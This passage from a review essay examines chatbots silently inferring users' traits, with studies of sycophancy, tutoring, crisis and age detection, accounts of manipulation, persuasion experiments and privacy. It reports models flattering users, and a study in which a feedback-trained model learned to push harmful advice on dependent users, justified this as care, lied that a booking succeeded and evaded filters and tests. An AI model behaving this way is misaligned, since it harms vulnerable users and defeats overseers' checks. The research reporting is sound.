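The third premise is that adaptation benefits the user, but much of the adaptation researchers have observed has no obvious benefit. In Xing and colleagues' simulations, the correlation between a user's trait and the chatbot's shift in the same trait averaged .38 for agreeableness and .34 for conscientiousness. Chatbots also became more agreeable with users who were less emotionally stable. The user choosing between two jobs might find that comforting, but they also need an assistant that will disagree with them.

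The evidence for this last pattern is limited. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 600 real conversations, the mirroring appeared again but the extra agreeableness towards less stable users didn't. A chatbot's questionnaire answers also can't show whether its advice has changed.

Mirroring doesn't reliably please people either. Brandt and Wang had 162 people chat for ten minutes with a companion chatbot that either kept a fixed style or adjusted to theirs with every message. People found the adjusting version less satisfying, by about a third of a standard deviation, and even rated it as less adaptive. The researchers suspect the constant shifts made it seem incoherent. Smoother matching might do better, but the result suggests that what works between friends may not work in software.

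Adaptation based on stereotypes can be wrong. Neplenbroek and colleagues built 14,000 simulated conversations in which users mentioned foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits that people associate with particular groups. The three models they tested inferred gender and race from these associations, sometimes even when the user had already stated something different. For example, a model could infer that a user was a woman after he asked about clothing design, even though he had introduced himself as a man. Even if silent guesses are acceptable in general, they shouldn't override what the user has said.

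Political guesses raise a different problem, because they can be right and still make an answer worse. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT accounts opinions on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes, without naming a party, and then asked eight questions on other subjects. The account with typically Republican opinions got more answers that mentioned "economy" and "local", and the one with typically Democratic opinions got more that mentioned "democracy" and "global". This was a small, qualitative comparison, and some of the differences may be due to chance. But a person who asks what a government should prioritize probably hopes to learn something, and they are less likely to if the answer uses their own side's vocabulary.

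Many researchers worry most about sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 American students. They gave models ten accounts of everyday conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had decided that the narrator was in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the narrator was at fault.

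| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with a memory profile of the user |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 73% | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change |

Llama became more sycophantic when it received the user's full conversations instead of a profile. Conversations unrelated to the user also made it more sycophantic, though less so, so the cause may be the extra text or the instruction to personalize more than anything the model had learned about the user. In the two models the researchers checked for this, sycophancy wasn't significantly related to how accurately the model had described the student's personality. That isn't strong evidence that personality is irrelevant, because the students rated the accuracy themselves, and people are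 easily impressed by descriptions of themselves.

Accuracy did matter for politics. When a model had a very accurate idea of a student's political views, its policy explanations matched those views more closely, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

GPT-5.1's result shows that a model can have a profile of its user without flattering them more. But GPT-5.2 did badly in a harder test. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated users who expressed a mistaken view in one conversation and later asked a question to which that view was relevant. On moral dilemmas that GPT-5.2 otherwise got right, it switched to the user's view 5.7% of the time when it had the whole earlier conversation, and 41.2% of the time when it had short notes extracted by Mem0, a commercial memory system. On science questions the rise was much smaller, from 1.1% to 3.5%. The two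 studies may differ because the profiles in Jain and colleagues' study were general, whereas these notes recorded the user's opinion on the matter in question.

Bensal and colleagues trace much of the problem to notes that keep the user's claim but drop the assistant's correction. When the simulated user had accepted the correction, sycophancy with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Including the assistant's side of the conversation or storing a summary of the whole exchange also helped. The experiments did not include personality notes, but a note like "worries about career decisions" could mislead in the same way if it leaves out the Friday deadline.

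### Where adaptation has helped

The clearest benefit comes from teaching. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results of 770 students from a five-month Python course the researchers ran in ten Taipei high schools. Every student had the same chatbot tutor. For a random half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each practice problem by estimating what the student had mastered and how fast they were learning, based partly on their conversations with the tutor and their edits to their code. The other half worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard.

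The first group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The researchers attribute the gain mainly to greater engagement.

This is good evidence that acting on an inference can help someone, but the inference was about knowledge, not personality. It was directly relevant to the task, and the next problem tested it. If the algorithm overestimated a student, the student got stuck and the estimate fell. An assistant that wrongly infers that a user is neurotic gets no such correction, because a somewhat anxious person could have written almost any message.

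There is less evidence that adapting to personality itself helps. Ahmad, Siemon and colleagues (2022) argue in *Designing Personality-Adaptive Conversational Agents for Mental Health Care* that mental health chatbots fall short because they can't tailor their responses to users' personalities, but their design study did not test whether patients improve. *PACIFIC* (2026) reports that Big Five traits helped models follow users' preferences when answering questions. That could make recommendations more welcome, though following someone's preferences doesn't always help them.

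A more direct test found less support for adapting. Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, asked 90 people to recall five moments from the past week and rate messages that encouraged them to exercise at those moments. GPT-4o wrote some of the messages using the person's Big Five scores and others without them. The scores made no detectable difference to how people rated a given message, even though they came from a questionnaire and not from the model's guesses.

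People who received a larger share of personality-based messages rated the messages more favourably overall. The researchers suggest that rapport builds with repeated contact. But they didn't assign these shares at random. The model decided separately whether to send each message, so the shares may reflect something else about the people or their situations. The study also didn't measure whether anyone exercised more.

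A useful precedent from education is learning styles, the idea that some students learn best from pictures and others from words. *Is it really a neuromyth?* (Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger, 2024) combined 21 studies and found a modest average benefit from matching teaching to style (0.31 standard deviations), while an earlier review, *The Modality-Specific Learning Style Hypothesis*, found none. Matching is worthwhile only if each group does better with its own method, and an average benefit doesn't show that. If everyone learns better from pictures, a study will find that "visual" students benefit from matching, but the sensible response is to give everyone pictures. Just 26% of the measures that Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger examined showed a benefit for at least two styles.

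The same question applies to the job-offer user. If a gentle opening and a clear list of risks help both anxious and calm people, the assistant can give them to everyone without inferring anything. To justify using an inferred trait, a developer would have to show that anxious users do better with one kind of answer and calm users with another.

### Asking the user, or letting them choose

Instead of guessing, an assistant can often ask a short question, such as "Do you want a quick recommendation, or shall we go through both offers?" The answer shows what this person wants today, which is more useful than an estimate of how neurotic they are in general. Too many such questions would be tiresome, so they make most sense when the answer would change the substance of the advice.

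Settings avoid the repeated interruptions. ChatGPT has offered a choice of personalities since the release of GPT-5. Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, went further and gave 60 people sliders for eight aspects of a chatbot's personality, which they could adjust during the conversation. Participants valued the control and reported greater trust. They also wanted different personalities for coping with a deadline, talking through a nightmare and leading a difficult team, so a single stored trait would not have captured what each person wanted.

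Brandt and Wang's experiment supports the same conclusion. People who designed their own avatar for the chatbot felt slightly more rapport with it, while covert matching did not help. However, choosing a chatbot's face isn't the same as choosing how it gives advice.

Users don't always choose what is good for them. One of the sliders controlled subservience, and a user who turns it up may get an assistant that agrees with everything. Chung and colleagues' tutor avoided giving answers until students had made a serious effort, and at least one student typed "Please tell me the answer." A slider that let students get answers sooner would have been popular and probably bad for learning. Letting users set the style removes the secrecy, but the developer still has to keep the advice honest at every setting.

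### Signs of suicidal distress

Waiting for permission could sometimes be dangerous. If a user writes that they don't want to be alive any more, an assistant should respond to what they wrote, ask directly whether they are thinking about suicide, and offer a crisis line, without first asking for consent to assess their mood.

This is a strong case for acting without permission, but it gives little support for acting without saying so, because asking the question reveals the concern and the user can answer that they were quoting a song. The assistant also doesn't need to decide whether the person is generally depressive, since it is responding to a state rather than a trait when it reacts to a possible emergency in the conversation.

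How sure the assistant should be depends on what it does next. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 involves a real risk, and that a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would flag 90 correctly and 999 wrongly, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct. That is acceptable if the assistant responds with a kind question and a phone number, but it would be much harder to defend if every flag sent the police to someone's door.

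Alerts to parents fall in between. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes how the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media tested alerts that OpenAI had promised for children in serious danger. A tester posing as a 13-year-old, on an account linked to a parent, talked for 15 minutes about harming herself without triggering an alert. A 30-minute test that included a statement about planning to end her life also triggered no alert, nor did an hour of conversation about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder.

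These failures are serious, and they show that assistants can do too little with what users tell them as well as too much. But the tests Fowler describes measure only missed cases. A system that alerted parents to every sad message would pass those tests, but teenagers might stop confiding in it.

The job-offer user's lost sleep doesn't count as an emergency. If ordinary worry did, the exception would cover almost everyone who asks for help with a hard decision.

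### Signs that a user is a child

Asking works badly when the user has a reason to lie. A 12-year-old who wants the adult version of a chatbot can claim to be 20, so a developer that wants to protect children has reason to estimate age from behaviour. The job-offer user has no similar reason to lie about how they'd like to hear the risks.

OpenAI has adopted this approach. According to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026), the company automatically enrols every user it detects as under 18 in a version of ChatGPT that avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings. This differs from acting on a silent personality guess because age is a fact that users know and can often prove. OpenAI also makes the same changes for everyone in the group and has announced them, so parents and researchers can judge whether they are reasonable.

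The system can still misjudge a user's age. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, the hints of childhood that changed film recommendations included questions about playground games, which parents and teachers also ask. It makes sense to accept more mistakes that put adults in the teenage version, which takes away some of their freedom, than mistakes that put children in the adult version, where they may lose important protection. But adults can correct the mistake only if they know about it. The system can tell users that they are in the teenage version, and how to challenge that, without revealing which cues it used, so telling them would do little to help a child evade it.

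Guessing a user's age correctly also isn't enough to protect them. Fowler reports that some of ChatGPT's protections for teenagers worked, but it still did children's homework for them. Better age detection wouldn't have prevented the missed alerts either, since the tester had presented herself as a 13-year-old and her account was already linked to a parent.

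## When adaptation becomes manipulation

An assistant that silently guesses a user is anxious might speak to them gently or sell them a coaching course. Most people would call only the sale manipulative, although both responses start from the same guess. Philosophers usually place manipulation between persuading people with reasons and forcing them, but they disagree about what sets it apart. Experimental researchers disagree about whether tailoring a message to someone's personality does much to change their mind.

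### What makes an influence manipulative

One view is that adaptation becomes manipulation when it is hidden. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Secrecy matters because people can discount an influence, such as a salesperson's charm, only if they know about it.

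The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that most of us call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative, even though they are obvious to the people subjected to them. This is a difficulty for the secrecy account, which holds that manipulation must be hidden. A defender can reply that someone who gives in to open nagging has still made their own decision, just for a bad reason, and so has not been manipulated. That reply is consistent, but it departs from how most people use the word "manipulative".

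Another answer is that manipulation bypasses reason. The usual example is subliminal advertising, if it worked as well as people imagine. Taken literally, this definition covers almost nothing, since even a guilt trip gives its target something to think about. But if it includes every influence that isn't an argument, it is too broad, because it would also cover pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets and dressing up for a job interview.

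More promising accounts of manipulation hold that it makes a person's thinking worse without bypassing it. In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle suggested that beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should fit the situation. A manipulator tries to make a person's beliefs, attention or emotions fall short of these standards. On this view, it is fine to make someone afraid of a real danger, but not more afraid than the danger warrants.

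A third account, from Joel Rudinow in 1978, is that manipulators either deceive people or play on a supposed weakness. This covers the guilt trip, which works on people who can't bear to disappoint others. It is also the account closest to personality inference, because "high in neuroticism" is the kind of weakness a manipulator might suppose someone has. The weakness need only be supposed, so an assistant that pushes coaching on a calm user because it has mistaken them for a nervous one has still tried to manipulate them.

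Rudinow's account needs a way to tell exploiting a weakness from making allowances for it, because a teacher who explains something slowly to a struggling student is also acting on a weakness. A reasonable test is what the person would choose without the weakness. The teacher helps the student reach the understanding they would have reached without the difficulty. A salesman who plays on someone's fear gets them to buy something they wouldn't otherwise have bought.

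### The accounts applied to the two job offers

| The assistant's answer | Is the influence hidden? | Does it make the user's thinking worse? | Does it exploit a weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Softens its tone | Yes, but it hardly affects the choice | No, and it may help | No |
| (b) Gives the start-up a two-in-three chance of surviving, not a one-in-three chance of failing | Yes | Only if the user ends up misjudging the risk | Only if it leads the user to a job they wouldn't choose with a clear head |
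| (c) Leaves out the start-up | Partly: the gap is visible but the reason isn't | Yes | Not obviously |
| (d) Pushes paid coaching | Partly: the pitch is visible but the reason isn't | Probably | Yes |

The softer tone in (a) can be acceptable under either of two accounts of manipulation, even if the user isn't told about it. Susser and colleagues treat secrecy as the only strictly necessary condition, and exploiting a weakness as the means of imposing a hidden influence. But they also require that someone means to hide the influence and that it affects the person's decision, so a gentle opening that doesn't affect the choice wouldn't qualify. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen defines manipulation more broadly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counts calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means as manipulation, but argues that manipulation isn't typically bad because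 so much of social life depends on it.

Philosophers have long discussed a medical version of (b). Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon says that 90% of patients survive it than if the surgeon says that 10% die. Some philosophers defend a surgeon who picks the more encouraging figure, arguing that the surgeon has to put it one way or the other. The encyclopedia's reply is that passengers in a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to shove a rival candidate out of the door. The same reply works against the argument that assistants may adapt however they like because they can't avoid adapting.

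An assistant can easily avoid (b) by giving both figures. One still has to come first, but a user who reads "about one in three fail and two in three survive" is less likely to be misled.

The assistant in (c) may be manipulating the user even if it means well and is right that they would hate working at a start-up. Most philosophers think that someone can be wrongly manipulated for their own good, which is why the debate about "nudges", such as putting the salad at eye level in a cafeteria, didn't end when their defenders showed that nudges help people. The user asked about two jobs, and the answer directs all their attention to one. By Noggle's standard, that is a fault in how the user reaches a decision, even if the decision is a good one.

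The account of manipulation as exploiting a weakness fits (d) best. But suppose everything in the pitch is true and the coaching is good. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes a politician who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about the environment. Klenk counts this as manipulation because he thinks manipulators are negligent: they choose a way of influencing people without caring whether it shows those people good reasons. By this standard, the coaching pitch would be manipulative if the assistant makes it because it sells, even if it is also good advice. The standard is demanding, and plenty of honest advertising would fail it.

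### Would it still work if the assistant announced it?

A popular shortcut is to ask whether the influence would still work if the assistant announced what it was doing and why. This test comes from the secrecy account, because if an influence works only when the person is unaware of it, telling them should make it fail.

It gives sensible results for (c) and (d). Most users would ask for the missing half of the answer if the assistant told them, "I've left out the start-up because you seem like an anxious person." Few would buy coaching after being told, "I'm recommending coaching because people as worried as you tend to buy it."

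But an influence can still work after it is disclosed, and still be manipulative. Imagine a companion chatbot whose user wants to go to bed. It replies that it knows they feel guilty about letting others down, and that it will be alone all night if they leave. It has disclosed both what it inferred and how it is using the inference, and the user may stay anyway. Disclosure can even add to the pressure. If the assistant told the job-offer user, "You're an anxious person, and anxious people who make big decisions alone tend to regret them," it would be disclosing what it had concluded about them, and the message would be more frightening than the original version.

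Conversely, an influence can be harmless even if announcing it would make it fail. A nurse giving a child an injection asks about the child's dog as a distraction. If she explained why she was asking, the child would look at the needle. Nobody would accuse her of wronging the child by keeping quiet, and the same goes for the softer tone in (a).

The test works better if we also ask why announcing the influence would spoil it. In the nurse's case, the announcement itself would bring back the distress she was trying to prevent. In the case of the missing start-up, the user would learn that the assistant filtered the options using a guess about them, which bears on their decision. In the coaching case, they would learn that the recommendation depends on what sells. The worrying kind of influence is the kind that fails because the person has learned a good reason to discount it.

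Under this version, (b) is a borderline case. A user who learns that the assistant chose the encouraging figure because they seemed anxious might not mind, since the two figures mean the same thing, but they might also wonder what else the assistant had made sound better than it was.

### The 2017 experiments on Facebook

The best-known evidence that tailoring messages to personality works predates chatbots. In 2017, Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and colleagues published three field experiments that together reached more than 3.5 million Facebook users. Facebook didn't let advertisers target people by personality, so the researchers targeted users who had Liked pages associated with a high or low score on one trait.

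In the largest experiment, a beauty retailer advertised to women whose Likes suggested that they were extraverted or introverted. One set of ads showed women enjoying themselves with other people, and the other was quieter. Women were more likely to buy when the ad matched their supposed personality. Across the experiments, matched ads drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalized ones.

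These are relative gains on a very low base. The beauty campaign reached about 3.1 million people and led to 390 purchases, or roughly one for every 8,000 people. A 50% increase would be valuable to a retailer but would leave almost everyone's behaviour unchanged.

The main criticism came in 2018 from Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson, who argued that the experiments weren't properly randomized. An advertiser on Facebook picks an audience, but Facebook's software selects who in that audience sees each advertisement, favoring the people most likely to respond. The extraverts who saw the lively advertisement may therefore have differed from those who saw the quiet one. If the software happened to show the matched advertisements to keener shoppers, matching would seem to work even if personality had no effect. Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain their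 results. Without random assignment, though, the experiments can't show how much of the gain came from personality.

### Better than which message?

Experiments with language models avoid that problem because researchers randomly assign the messages participants see. But they raise another problem, which is choosing what to compare a tailored message with.

Suppose a campaign writes ten messages for the general public. The average one moves opinion by 3 percentage points and the best one by 6. A tailored message that also moves opinion by 6 points is twice as effective as the average message, but it gains nothing for a campaign that would have tested its ten messages and used the best one. Some experiments make tailoring look even better by comparing a tailored message with one written for the wrong kind of person.

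Ben Tappin and colleagues made the stricter comparison in 2023, using political messages written by people. In their first study, choosing a message to suit the recipient was on average at least 70% more persuasive than the alternatives, which included sending everyone the single best message. But the advantage came mostly from one of the two policy issues tested, and tailoring messages to more than one of the recipient's characteristics added nothing.

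A campaign can buy data on a person's age, sex and party, or a user can state those details, but personality usually has to be inferred. Results from studies that tailor messages to one kind of information also don't carry over to the other.

### Tailoring to demographics and politics

In an experiment that Francesco Salvi and colleagues published in 2025, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. Some of the opponents received basic facts about the participants they debated, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, participants' odds of moving towards its side were about 81% higher than with a human opponent who had none. For example, if 30% of participants would have moved towards a human opponent's side, about 44% would have moved towards GPT-4's. Without the facts, GPT-4's advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance.

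This is good evidence that GPT-4 with personal facts can beat an ordinary person, but weaker evidence that the facts made the difference. GPT-4's advantage was clear with the facts and uncertain without them, which doesn't establish a clear difference between the two conditions. The experiment also didn't compare tailored GPT-4 with the best untailored argument GPT-4 could produce.

Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested tailoring more directly in a 2024 study of 8,587 people, using single political messages written by GPT-4. Messages tailored to the reader's demographics and politics moved opinion by about 4.8 percentage points, compared with about 6.2 for untailored messages. The difference could be due to chance, but tailoring showed no advantage.

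Hackenburg, Tappin and others then ran much larger experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with 19 models about political issues. Giving a model information about the user increased its persuasive effect by less than one percentage point on average. Further training for persuasiveness and instructions on how to argue had much larger effects. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, which is a worry whether or not a model tailors its arguments to the user.

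*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) is closer to everyday advertising. Americans read short posts asking for donations to cancer charities, some written by people and some by GPT-4.5, and could split a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. A post could be generic, tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, or tailored to someone quite different. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post meant for a young, left-leaning woman with no religion.

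Posts by GPT-4.5 raised slightly more money than human-written posts in both experiments. Tailoring helped in the second experiment (642 participants), but the abstract reports no such gain for the first (658 participants), where wrongly tailored posts did worse.

The penalty for wrong tailoring matters for silent inference because an assistant has to guess a user's personality, whereas participants had told the researchers their age and politics. Suppose a correct guess gains as much as a wrong one loses. An assistant that is right 60% of the time, which is generous for a trait guessed from one ordinary conversation, would get only a fifth of the gain from perfect guessing. Real mistakes probably lose less than this, since few people are in every respect the opposite of what the assistant guessed. But an experiment that uses people's own answers will overstate what an assistant can achieve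 by guessing.

### Tailoring to personality

There is less evidence about personality itself. In 2024, Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT write messages for people with particular psychological profiles, including Big Five traits. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) summarizes their finding that, across four studies, the matched messages did better than ones that weren't personalized. This doesn't show that they would do better than the best alternative message.

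Meguellati and colleagues tested one-line advertisements for an imaginary phone on 400 people. GPT-3.5 wrote one line for people high in openness and one for people high in neuroticism, and the researchers took two human-written lines from an earlier study. Each participant rated one of the four advertisements, then took a personality questionnaire.

People high in openness reported a higher intention to buy in response to GPT-3.5's openness line than other people did, averaging 4.14 out of 5 against 3.69. The neuroticism line had no such effect. People high in neuroticism averaged 3.77 and everyone else averaged 4.15, the opposite of what an advertiser would want, though the difference could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that anxious people may become more cautious when an advertisement touches on their worries. If so, the coaching pitch in (d) might put off some of the people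 it is aimed at.

The openness result has a simpler explanation than matching. The researchers compared different people's ratings of the same advertisement, and people who are curious and like new things may rate any advertisement for a new phone more highly. To rule this out, the researchers would need to show that the same people rated an untailored line lower.

In the same paper's second experiment, which didn't involve personality, 800 people chose between a complete advertisement made by a person and one made with newer AI models. They preferred the AI version by 59.1% to 40.9%. The AI advertisements did best when they appealed to expert authority or popularity, and had no real advantage when they used "limited time only". A researcher with no training in advertising had picked the AI advertisements by eye, to stand in for an ordinary user of these tools. The models and questions differed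 from those in the first experiment, so the two experiments can't be used to compare the value of good writing with that of tailoring. The second does show that an AI advertisement can do well without any information about the viewer.

A meta-analysis doesn't settle the question either. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and people (0.02 standard deviations). Only one of the seven, the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, tested personalization. The search for studies also ended in May 2025, so it missed newer work such as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

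Language models seem able to persuade people, and tailoring a decent message sometimes seems to make it slightly more persuasive. Nobody has shown that using an inferred personality trait makes a message more persuasive than the best one a model could write for everyone.

That is only partly reassuring. As with weak personality estimates, a gain too small to notice in one person can still add up across a million users. Most of these experiments also tested only the wording of a single message or a short conversation, as Hölbling and colleagues note. An assistant with memory can also choose its timing, for example by waiting until the job-offer user has had a sleepless week before bringing up the coaching.

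### A chatbot that could read heart rate

One recent experiment did test adaptation during a conversation, and found a much larger effect. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people talk to a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot through a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each participant picked four of their own opinions, on subjects such as education and the cost of living, and the chatbot argued against one in each of four conversations lasting six to eight minutes.

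Each participant had four conversations with the chatbot, which received the sensor readings in two of them. Participants wore the same headset throughout, so nothing visible changed. They first had one conversation of each kind without knowing that the chatbot could receive the readings. The experimenter then told them, and they had one more of each kind.

While the sensing was secret, people found the chatbot much more persuasive when it had the readings, rating it 3.75 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.33 without them. The difference was 1.42 points, but with so few people the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.2.

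People's opinions also shifted towards the chatbot's side in 25 of the 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and in 12 of the 46 without it (26%). These figures include the conversations after the disclosure, so they don't measure secret sensing alone. They exclude three conversations in which the participant started out neutral.

The experiment can't show whether the readings from people's bodies made the chatbot more persuasive, because its two versions also differed in their instructions. The version with sensing was told to work out the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt without mentioning the signals. The other version had neither the readings nor these instructions. A chatbot with the same instructions but no sensors might have been just as persuasive by adapting to what people said.

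In a small preliminary test, Wei and colleagues asked four researchers to judge whether the chatbot's replies adapted to emotion. The researchers saw adaptation in nearly every judgment when the chatbot had both readings and instructions, in 15% when it had only the instructions, and in 3% when it had only the readings. This suggests that the readings affected what the chatbot wrote. But the researchers weren't rating persuasiveness, and a reply can adapt to an emotion the person doesn't have. To isolate the effect of the readings, a future study could give the chatbot the same instructions and somebody else's heart rate.

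The transcripts suggest another explanation. On average, 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark when it had the readings, compared with 92% when it didn't. It seems to have made more assertions and asked fewer questions when it had the readings, and people may find a confident opponent more persuasive regardless of their pulse.

The study also offers limited evidence on the announcement test. After the disclosure, the advantage of sensing in people's ratings fell from 1.42 points to 0.33, and the remaining difference could be chance. Knowing about the influence may have weakened it, but the disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or familiarity might explain some of the fall. The researchers also found no clear change in how far opinions moved, so people may have thought less of the chatbot and still been influenced by it.

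Knowing about the sensors didn't help participants recognize their effect. One participant who knew the chatbot was using the signals recalled, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." Telling users what data an assistant uses, but not how the data changes its answer, leaves them suspicious but unable to act on their suspicion.

The chatbot in this study responded to passing states rather than personality. If further experiments confirm the result, adapting to how someone is reacting now may be more persuasive than adapting to their personality.

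### How training can single out susceptible users

In all these experiments, someone was trying to persuade people. But an assistant can also learn to exploit people's weaknesses when its developer only wanted to satisfy users.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users to show how this could happen. A small Llama model talked to language models playing users, which gave it the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model to produce more of what earned approval and less of what didn't, then repeated the process several times. The model had already been through safety training and mostly behaved well at the start.

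In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for users who wanted to do something harmful, such as going back to drugs. Most users approved of sensible advice, but a minority, whom the researchers described as gullible or too dependent on the therapist, approved when the model encouraged the harmful behavior. Even when only 2% of users were in this minority, the model learned to identify and encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

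This has the same structure as a silent inference about personality. The model picked up cues in the user's background and treated some users differently because of them, without disclosing it. The results were similar when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility, so the cues didn't have to be blatant. In two versions of the same conversation that differed only in the user's character, the trained model gave a responsible answer to the independent user and a harmful one to the dependent user.

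When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning first, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. A model's written reasoning isn't always a faithful record, so this may not be how it arrived at the advice. Either way, a developer who read the reasoning might find only expressions of concern for the user.

The experiment used simulated users, and the minority who rewarded bad advice did so more consistently than real people would. The models were also small by today's standards. The results show that this kind of training can produce targeting, but not that any assistant on the market does it. Still, in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering, and later named a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one probable cause. Users noticed within days because the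 flattery was general. It would have been much harder to spot if it had been aimed at only 2% of them.

Whether the trained therapist *manipulates* its users depends on whether manipulation requires intention. No developer in this scenario wants to harm dependent people, and it is doubtful that a small language model wants anything. Some philosophers would therefore call the result "manipulation-like". Klenk's account applies more easily because it treats manipulation as a kind of negligence, which doesn't require intention. The training rewards whatever users approve of, whether or not the advice gives them good reasons. If anyone is responsible for that, it is the developer who chose the reward.

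The obvious remedies only partly worked. Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, but the harmful behaviour mostly remained. They also had another model filter out harmful conversations before training, which worked in some settings. In one setting, the assistant had to book tickets with a faulty tool and learned to lie that the booking had gone through. Filtering stopped the lying, but the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

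Standard tests missed the problem as well. After training with 2% susceptible users, the model scored the same as the original on tests of flattery and toxic language. Those tests don't include the cues that trigger the bad behaviour. Even a tester who tried the model on 20 invented users, drawn at random from the same population, would have about a two-in-three chance of including no susceptible ones.

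## Consent and disclosure for inferred traits

A user who sends a message agrees, at least loosely, to let the assistant read it. It is less clear that they agree to whatever the assistant concludes about them. The job-offer user chose to mention the Friday deadline and the lost sleep, but not neuroticism, and might have written differently had they known the assistant would look for it.

### Does sharing the words mean sharing the conclusion?

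In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, Mainz (2022) argues that anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anybody's right to privacy. In one of his examples, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, so Tom knows that Smith's kidneys don't work properly. Smith doesn't realize that dialysis reveals this, and he wouldn't want Tom to know. But it is hard to say what Tom did wrong, since he only combined something Smith told him with something he had read in a textbook.

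Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, take the opposite view. They think people can't waive a right by accident, so someone who publishes a fact keeps their right to privacy over anything they didn't know it revealed and would have wanted to hide. They discuss Radar, an app that the suicide-prevention charity Samaritans launched in 2014. Radar scanned public tweets for signs of distress and alerted followers who had signed up for it, without telling the tweets' author. Samaritans said privacy wasn't an issue because the tweets were public. Many Twitter users disagreed, and the charity took the app offline nine days after launch.

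Radar inferred people's states of mind from messages they had written for another purpose, much as an assistant might. But it also sent its guesses to other people, so the anger may have been more about the alerts than the inferences.

Rumbold and Wilson accept that Sherlock Holmes would infringe a woman's right to privacy just by working out, from her stories at a party, that she had an illness she was trying to hide. It seems unreasonable to expect Holmes not to draw that inference, since he can hardly help it. It is less unreasonable to expect this of a company, which can decide what its assistant looks for and stores.

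Mainz's principle permits making an inference, not acting on it, so an assistant that leaves out the start-up still needs a separate defence. *The impossibility of a moral right to privacy* similarly argues that people can have rights against certain ways of getting or using information about them, but not against others simply having it.

The principle also applies only if the original information was obtained legitimately. Mainz suggests that Tom might have deceived Smith if he had asked about the dialysis to find out about the kidneys, knowing that Smith didn't see the connection. In Peters and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot instructed to hide that it was evaluating people did something close to this, unlike an ordinary assistant that notices a worried phrase while answering a question. Finally, Mainz assumes that Tom's inference is correct, but guesses about personality are often wrong.

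### Contextual integrity

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech argues that protecting privacy means respecting the norms of the setting in which people share information. Her theory doesn't rest on consent. For example, a doctor who discusses a patient's rash with a specialist respects the norms of medical care, but would break them by mentioning it to the patient's employer.

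Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes any flow of information by five features. For the job-offer messages, they might be:

- the subject, whom the information is about: the user
- the sender: also the user
- the recipient: the assistant and the company that runs it
- the type of information: career plans and a bad week's sleep
- the transmission principle, or the condition on which the information flows: in confidence, to get help with a decision

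Consent is only one possible transmission principle. Information can also flow, for example, because the law requires it or because both sides reveal something about themselves.

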